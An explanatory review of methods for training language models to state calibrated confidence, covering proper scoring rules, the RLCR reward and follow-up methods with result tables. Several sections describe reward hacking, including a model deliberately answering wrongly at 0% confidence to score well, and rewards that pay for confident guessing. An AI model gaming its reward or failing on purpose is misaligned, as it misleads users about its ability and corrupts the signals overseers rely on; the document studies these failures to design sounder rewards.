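# Training Language Models to State Calibrated Confidence, and How the Rewards Are Gamed

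## How a model's confidence is scored and trained

Confidence calibration trains a language model to give probabilities for its answers that match how often those answers are right. Language models state false claims as confidently as true ones, so a reader who cannot check the answers has little way to tell them apart. Researchers have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Some researchers reward the model for giving accurate probabilities, while others reward it for saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong, or for giving the same answer each time it gets the same question.

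Every such reward is a proxy for what its designers want, and training favours whatever earns the reward, including behaviour they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. So it is an open question whether a model trained on its confidence becomes honest about its uncertainty or learns an easier habit that scores just as well.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

Models are usually trained to reason through problems with a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The grader is whatever determines which reward an answer gets, and it can be an answer key, a string match, a program or another model.

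Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. The same is true for any chance above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post announcing a paper of the same name, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model also gets the same reward whether it says "certainly 10 September" or "10 September, but I'm guessing".

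Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who leaves no exam question blank. If one model signals its uncertainty correctly and never asserts a falsehood, and a copy of it guesses wherever the original would abstain, the copy scores higher on any test that counts only right answers. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), briefly proves that guessing beats abstaining on such a test whatever the test-taker believes. If some answer must be right, at least one candidate has a chance above zero of being right, while abstaining has no chance of being marked right.

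*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also explains where a model's factual errors come from. A model begins by learning to predict text, and it can only memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to hold back on those questions, but the paper argues that the tests developers use to judge models discourage this. Of the ten influential benchmarks it reviews, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up facts.

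Their most telling numbers come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. It gets 4.6 more questions right in every hundred, and 56 more wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and edged ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, so it had been losing because it held back and not because it knew less. They also tried a crude fix on four larger models: ask twice, and abstain if the two answers disagree. Errors fell for all four. So did accuracy, from 71% to 61% in the case of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a developer watching only that column would have thrown the fix away. (Their own remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question.)

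All this establishes an incentive. Leaderboards pass it on to the models only if developers use these scores to choose data and training methods, which is plausible, but the paper asserts this without measuring it. Reinforcement learning on a correctness reward passes the incentive on directly, because the exam score is the training signal.

### Measuring stated confidence

A model states its confidence by writing, beside its answer, a probability that the answer is right, such as 0.7 or 70%. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training directly shapes the number an ordinary classifier outputs, whereas a language model writes "80%" as a token, one of the word fragments that make up all its text. Nothing guarantees that this token is connected to the model's chance of being right.

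Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given at 70%, 70% are right. The common measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

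Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Zero is perfect.

A model can get a perfect ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of exactly 0, because all ten answers fall in one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6.

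AUROC catches this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the model that always writes 60%, every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as coin-flipping. AUROC has the opposite blind spot, since it looks only at the order of the numbers and ignores their size. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is sensitive to both. With the same ten answers and four ways of labelling them:

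| Confidence written beside the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 30% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 80% on five (four of them right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Lower is better for ECE and Brier, higher for AUROC.

The top row closely matches a real result. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a plain correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then asked the model for its confidence. It was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly those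 scores.

For the second row, the same researchers fitted a simple classifier to the trained model's internal activations to predict whether each answer was right. ECE fell to 0.10, but AUROC was only 0.55, and the Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 that stating 63% for every answer would have scored. The classifier had captured roughly how often the model was right overall, but almost nothing about which answers were right.

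### Scores that reward the truth

If the Brier score is to serve as a reward, one would like to know that exaggeration doesn't pay. Let $p$ be the true chance that an answer is right and $q$ the confidence stated. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; q^2 - 2pq + p \;=\; (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not contain $q$, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A scoring rule is proper if truthful reporting gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if, as here, every other report does worse.

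A small change can make a scoring rule improper. If the Brier score used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 when the forecaster states 70% and 0.30 when the forecaster states 100%. The forecaster would therefore do better to claim certainty. Under the actual Brier score, the average penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so stating 70% is better.

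The other standard choice is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also strictly proper, because the expected score $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$ peaks where $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is at $q = p$. The log score puts no limit on the penalty for a confident error, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log score of −4.6, using natural logarithms. At 99.9% the values are 0.998 and −6.9, and at 100% they are 1 and minus infinity.

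### A forecaster who picks the event

The proof above took $p$ as given. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster, who does not choose the weather. On a day with a 50% chance of rain, even the best possible forecast receives an average penalty of 0.25.

A language model produces the answer and then forecasts whether it is right, so it also controls $p$, the probability that the answer is right. Suppose its best attempt at a question has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and states 50% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If it instead gives an obviously wrong answer and states 0% confidence, its score is 0. This is better even than the expected score for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, which is about 0.05 when the model states 95% confidence. If the Brier score were the whole reward, the best policy on any question the model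 wasn't certain to get right would be to give an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, and the model would still be perfectly calibrated.

A model may answer wrongly on purpose, with low stated confidence, if that gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Damani and colleagues raise the same worry about their own reward, which adds the correctness reward to the Brier score. To prevent it, Tan, Lin and colleagues add a requirement to proper scoring, which they call "best effort": when the model states its true chance of being right, its expected reward must rise with that chance. The Brier score alone fails this requirement. If the true chance is $p$, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which falls from 0 to −0.25 as $p$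 goes from 0 to one half, then rises back to 0 as $p$ goes to 1.

Early scoring-rule theory excluded forecasts that influence the event they predict. In 1956 John McCarthy assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote this assumption and prove that, without it, the classical rules do not in general elicit correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, had already shown that for any strictly proper rule there are situations where exactly one forecast would remain true once announced, but the expert scores higher by announcing a different one. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run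 and depositors read the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, points out that a proper rule can reward an expert for manipulating the world.

In that literature, publishing a forecast changes the event it predicts. The problem is simpler and in a way worse with a language model, because the model forecasts its own success and can always fail on purpose. It can change the outcome without influencing depositors or markets.

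### From a reward to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The model writes several responses, the grader and reward formula give each a numerical reward, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

A reward of 0.6 is good on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline for comparison. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Many of the confidence experiments use GRPO. *DeepDiver* (2025) describes responses above the average as having a positive "advantage" and those below it as having a negative one. GRPO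 then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that matters for calibration, and the update makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage. A clipping rule limits how much the training objective can gain from changing the policy in a single update.

Suppose a model trained with the correctness reward writes eight responses to a hard question, of which one is a lucky correct guess, four are wrong guesses and three are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so before the division the correct guess has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other seven has −0.125. The update therefore pushes "I don't know" down exactly as hard as the wrong answers. If the lucky guess had also been wrong, all eight responses would have scored 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes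 nothing to the update, however many of its responses were wrong. Over many hard questions, then, the updates sometimes make "I don't know" less likely and never make it more likely.

The example also shows that the whole method is limited to reinforcing what the model happens to write. If the model never writes "I don't know", or never writes a confidence below 80%, a reward for doing so has no effect.

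Many GRPO runs also include a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing the response and the frozen copy's. The training objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence. If the policy drifts toward responses the frozen copy would almost never produce, such as refusals to every question, the objective improves only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty.

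The penalty restrains good and bad changes equally. It holds back a model that is learning to refuse everything as much as one that is unlearning a habit of writing 95% beside every answer. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. Damani and colleagues also train without it, so only the reward and the clipping restrain the policy in their experiments.

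Training can produce a miscalibrated model for different reasons. The reward may encourage the wrong behaviour, as the correctness reward encourages guessing. The reward may be sound, but the algorithm may distort it when computing the update. Or both may be sound, but the grader may be wrong about which answers are correct. Damani and colleagues grade HotpotQA by exact string match, which can count a right answer as an error if its wording is unexpected, and Kalai and colleagues note that models used as judges sometimes accept long answers that are incorrect. The trained model may look equally miscalibrated in all three cases, but a better scoring rule would help only in the first.

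### What "honest" could mean

People who ask for honest confidence may be asking for different things, and a reward that secures one of them can miss the others.

One possible goal is calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is measured over a set of answers, so no single answer can pass or fail. It is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by writing 60% beside every answer if 60% of the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that gets every question wrong and writes 0% each time is also calibrated, while a model that is always right but always writes 0% has the worst possible calibration error.

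Developers may want the model to report its own internal estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it reflects the model's beliefs, assuming that one can ascribe beliefs to the model at all. An overconfident person who sincerely says "90%" and is right half the time is honest in this sense but badly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated without being honest. It might learn from wording alone to state 20% confidence on questions about obscure dates, and be right on about 20% of them, without drawing on any internal information about the particular answer.

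Testing for this requires a measure of the model's internal estimate other than its stated confidence. One candidate is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. In the correctness-trained model of Damani and colleagues, those probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance. The model therefore contained information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect. However, the token probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, so they probably shouldn't be taken as what the model "really" believed.

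Stated confidence can also be judged by whether it gives the reader a false impression. Readers assume that an answer is the model's best attempt and that the number beside it is about this question. Suppose a model could answer correctly but deliberately writes a wrong answer and marks it 2%. That number can be calibrated and faithfully report the model's estimate, but the reader will still conclude that the model couldn't answer the question.

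## Rewarding accuracy and confidence together: the RLCR experiments

The Brier score on its own pays a model to fail on purpose, so Damani and colleagues add the correctness reward back in. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

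$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### What the reward pays for

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as derived earlier, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

An honest report, $q = p$, therefore earns $p^2$ on average, and any other report earns less. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. This is the paper's main theorem, and it means that RLCR meets the "best effort" requirement of Tan, Lin and colleagues. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right:

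| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deliberate error at zero confidence also earns 0, so the honest attempt beats it by 0.49. The margin gets thin on hard questions, though. With a 5% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.0025. (The guarantee also depends on the weights and on the choice of score, and it fails if the log score replaces the Brier score.)

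Averaged over many questions, the reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, so it is also higher when the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of questions right and states 60% confidence in every answer averages 0.36. With the same accuracy, it would average 0.60 if it stated 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones.

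The theorem treats success as random, with probability $p$. Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and Damani and colleagues note that $p$ only makes sense for a predictor with limited information or computation. The theorem also describes the best possible policy but does not show whether training will find it.

### Training with some of the evidence missing

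The main experiment trains Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions include both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third include only one, and a third include neither. Low confidence is therefore appropriate for many questions, and the model can often detect from the prompt that information is missing. A second experiment uses 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. The researchers kept only problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker had made training unstable.

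Both experiments use GRPO with 32 responses per question and without dividing by the standard deviation. A small extra reward encourages the model to follow the required format.

The researchers compared RLCR with a model trained on the correctness reward alone. That model had not been trained to state its confidence, so they appended a sentence to its finished output prompting it for a number. They also tried an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model predicts whether the first model's solution is right. The linear probe described earlier applies the same idea with less compute.

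| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA test questions that came with all their evidence, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower, well within the error margin of about three points. On held-out questions that, like the training questions, had evidence missing, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.08.

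RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03, but most of its gain came from learning the right average level of confidence, which is the easier part. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, against 0.37 for the correctness-trained model. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that RLCR also learned something about which answers were more likely to be wrong. It did better at this when evidence was missing (AUROC 0.80), presumably because a missing paragraph is easier to detect than a subtle mistake.

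On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy went from 72.9% to 72.7%. The separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's advantages over the classifier are that it needs one model instead of two and that the HotpotQA-trained model did better on unfamiliar datasets.

The method also worked on two other models, but less well. After HotpotQA training, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the correctness reward. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. With RLCR, both models had an AUROC of only 0.58.

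### Does the written analysis matter?

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis at test time and prompted the correctness-trained model to write one.

| Model | Analysis written? | Tokens | HotpotQA ECE | Brier | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
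| RLCR | yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | no | 113 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Correctness reward | yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward | no | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward clearly accounts for most of the improvement, since asking an overconfident model to reflect on its uncertainty barely helps. But without the analysis, the RLCR model's Brier score is hardly better than the 0.24 it could get by stating the same confidence every time, so the analysis probably contributes a good part of its ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The comparison also doesn't show what the reward would achieve in a model that had never written analyses, because the RLCR model wrote them throughout training and stopped only at test time.

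To test whether the analyses contain useful information, the researchers trained classifiers to predict correctness, some from RLCR outputs with the confidence number deleted and others from the correctness-trained model's outputs. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR outputs. At 7 billion parameters the advantage disappeared, which suggests that a more capable classifier can find the same warning signs in the solution itself.

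### Voting with confidence

A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent. If the model also states its confidence in each answer, each vote can be weighted by that confidence. Suppose three sampled answers are "Lyon", each with 30% confidence, and two are "Paris", with 80% and 70%. Lyon wins a plain vote, but Paris wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.9.

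Damani and colleagues tested the weighted vote with the HotpotQA-trained model on seven datasets. On average, it was more accurate than a plain vote, picking the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability the model gave its own text. They show these gains only as curves, without giving numbers. They also sampled several analyses of one fixed answer and averaged the resulting confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly because the confidences were already similar.

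### Where RLCR falls short

On unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model's average ECE was still 0.21, and this average combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, nearly all of it from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it claims near-certainty everywhere and the questions are easy. The RLCR model seems to have carried over a middling level of confidence from its training questions and adjusted it too little.

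The model's confidences can also contradict each other. If it gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one can be right, its confidences in those answers should sum to at most 1. On HotpotQA the sums cluster around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceed 1, though by less than for the model trained only for correctness.

In the mathematics experiment the analyses were often generic, so the researchers tried a warm-up stage of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. They took 500 of the untrained model's solutions, had the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 critique them, and trained the model on the result before starting RLCR. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

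Most of the lost accuracy came from a formatting habit the model learned in mathematics training, though it first looked like forgetting. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt, warning it not to put arbitrary numbers there, raised accuracy to 49.8%. This also removed some of the calibration advantage, as ECE on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.18 to 0.21.

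### Confidences that bunch on a few values

Later work suggests why stated confidence adjusts too little. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models before any confidence training. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and they tended to state the same few high values even when their answers were wrong.

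Such a habit is hard to train away. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, only about 3% of groups of 32 will contain it, and the reward can't favour it in the others. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this choice, the average update to each confidence value is proportional to the probability that the language model writes it. In a real network the values share parameters, so the proof explains why the habit tends to persist but doesn't show that training can't break it.

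Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE, but AUROC did not rise during training, and the model kept using few distinct confidence values. Between an easier mathematics benchmark and a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. Another confidence-training method in the experiments, C3RL, lowered AUROC on mathematics from the untrained model's 0.72 to 0.68. RLCR raised it to 0.82 on the same benchmarks, so the model did learn to separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree, even though AUROC did not rise during training.

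Bunching may also depend on the training questions. Damani and colleagues' histogram shows their HotpotQA model using the whole confidence range, with many scores between 40% and 80%. The model was trained on thousands of questions with missing evidence, which gave it an incentive to state low confidence.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong answers 20%, so the average target is still 40%. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, they then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model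 learns confidence from all the responses but imitates the reasoning of only the correct ones.

Starting RLCR from this model instead of the ordinary one lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both, whereas the earlier warm-up had reduced it.

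### Reading the confidence instead of writing it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, drop the written number altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. Where the number would have gone, a program reads the probability the model gives each token and computes

$$q = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

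Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a confidence of 0.75. Because $q$ varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can compute directly which way to move it and by how much. A model whose confidence is always 0.95 is corrected toward 0.30 without first having to write "30%" by chance.

In one mathematics run on Qwen3-8B, CREDO had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.09 versus 0.17), a higher AUROC (0.93 versus 0.84) and higher accuracy (75.3% versus 68.2%). A developer who wants the model to answer only above some confidence could choose from 372 usable thresholds on mathematics with CREDO's readings, compared with 15 with RLCR's written numbers.

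Finer confidence numbers alone explain little of CREDO's gain over RLCR. Fan and colleagues took the trained RLCR model and averaged over all the digits it might have written, which gives a smooth confidence without retraining. In the same mathematics run, this raised AUROC slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, and barely changed ECE, from 0.167 to 0.164. When training the model's answers, CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence. Without that weighting, CREDO's accuracy on mathematics was 72.1% and its ECE was 0.12, still better than RLCR but by a smaller margin.

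A practical drawback of CREDO is that the model's confidence no longer appears in the text. Readers see one of two tokens instead, and only whoever runs the model can see the probability behind it.

### Asking before the answer, or for several answers

In RLCR, the model states its confidence after it has finished working on the question. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence first. The method, CoCA, samples a group of responses to each question and rewards each stated confidence for being close to the fraction of the group that is correct. A separate reward for correctness applies only to the answer.

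CoCA stated its confidence after about 10 tokens on mathematics, compared with 840 for RLCR, which is early enough to send a hard question to a stronger model before trying to solve it. Its AUROC on mathematics was lower, at 0.73 against 0.85. This makes sense because a confidence stated before the solution can reflect how hard the question is but not a mistake in the solution. CoCA's AUROC was higher than RLCR's by 0.07 on code and 0.03 on factual questions.

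The RLCR group itself has extended the method to several answers at once. In Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, the model gives three different answers, each with its own confidence, and earns a point for every correct one minus the average of the three Brier penalties. The fair comparison with ordinary RLCR is the confidence in the top answer:

| Task | ECE, one answer | ECE, three answers | Top-answer accuracy, one answer | Top-answer accuracy, three answers |
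|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.01 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA, evidence missing | 0.13 | 0.31 | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.37 | 27% | 48% |

The HotpotQA failure is another form of bunching. The model strongly tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, which implies that one of them had to be right, but the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. In principle the reward should have corrected this, but Puri and colleagues report that the model did not explore enough for that to happen.

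### Is the accuracy really free?

The theorem implies no conflict between accuracy and calibration, and the original experiments found almost none. Several later groups have run RLCR as a baseline for their own methods. For example, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three models on mathematics. The table compares these reruns with the original results.

| Source | Model and task | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
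|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues (CalibSFT) | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
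| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR improved ECE every time, but always by less than it had on HotpotQA. Accuracy usually dropped by one to three points, and in one case by more than seven. Groups promoting a rival method have little reason to tune RLCR carefully, so these figures may somewhat understate how well it performs.

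One possible cause is that RLCR gives a whole response a single reward. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, seven at 90% confidence and one at 85%. A correctness reward would produce no update, but RLCR reinforces the 85% response, including its faulty reasoning. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes this reinforcement as strong as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get under the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues removed the division, which may have helped them avoid the problem. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. RLCR lost no accuracy in the CalibSFT experiments, which kept the division. In the CoCA experiments, a shared reward for answer and confidence gave higher accuracy on mathematics than separate rewards did, 52.8% to 49.9%.

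Lee and Lee try to recover the lost accuracy by having the model state a second confidence in its reasoning. Their reward is RLCR's minus a penalty, which applies to any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right and to any confidence stated in the reasoning when it is wrong. On the Llama model, this gave 56.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.25, both better than RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, it lowered ECE on all three models, for example from 0.20 to 0.16 on Qwen2.5-7B.

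However, the extra penalty means the reward is no longer proper, because it favors understated confidence. The reward now penalizes high confidence in a right answer unless the model also states high confidence in its reasoning, and it penalizes high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With both penalties at full weight, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of about 58%. Understatement will improve the ECE of a model that starts out overconfident, and this may account for some of the gain on unfamiliar tasks.

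Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight on the Brier term and found that changing it traded accuracy against ECE without reliably improving both. Their alternative, RLCM, stops the reasoning at several points and has the model answer from each, to estimate how promising the reasoning was so far. A small probe estimates confidence from the model's activations at the same points, and the reward grows with the gap between the probe's confidence at promising and unpromising points. They report better accuracy and calibration than RLCR on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems. In that comparison, RLCR was again less well calibrated where it was less accurate, with an ECE of 0.07 on MATH-500, where it got 89% right, and 0.24 on AIME 2024, where it got 47% right.

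## Rewards under which a wrong answer pays

Damani and colleagues add a correctness reward to the Brier score so that the model keeps trying to answer. Other methods reward only how well the stated confidence matches the outcome, which is riskier if training can change the answer as well as the confidence.

### Training the confidence alone

In ConfTuner, the training signal applies only to the number. Li and colleagues let the model write an answer, grade it, and then read off the probability that the model gives to each whole number from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. Training lowers the loss

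$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(c - \tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has an 80% chance of writing 90 and a 20% chance of writing 10. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65, and shifting probability from 90 to 10 reduces it. On average, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. As with CREDO, the model doesn't have to write a low number by chance first.

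This is supervised training, not reinforcement learning. The loss applies after the answer is written and graded, so it gives the model no incentive to answer differently. The answers may still change as a side effect, because the same network produces both the answer and the stated confidence.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other datasets. They also trained the same models with an earlier method, SaySelf. The table gives the average ECE over the five datasets.

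| Model | Untrained | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

ConfTuner's gains were uneven. On HotpotQA itself, it cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.48 to 0.04, but the Qwen model's only from 0.63 to 0.42. On school mathematics problems, the Qwen model's ECE stayed at 0.13.

SaySelf (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first fine-tunes a model on confidence targets taken from how often its answers are right, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with a log score, clipped to limit the penalty for a confident error. These descriptions follow Tan and colleagues, who note that both methods treat accuracy as secondary to calibration.

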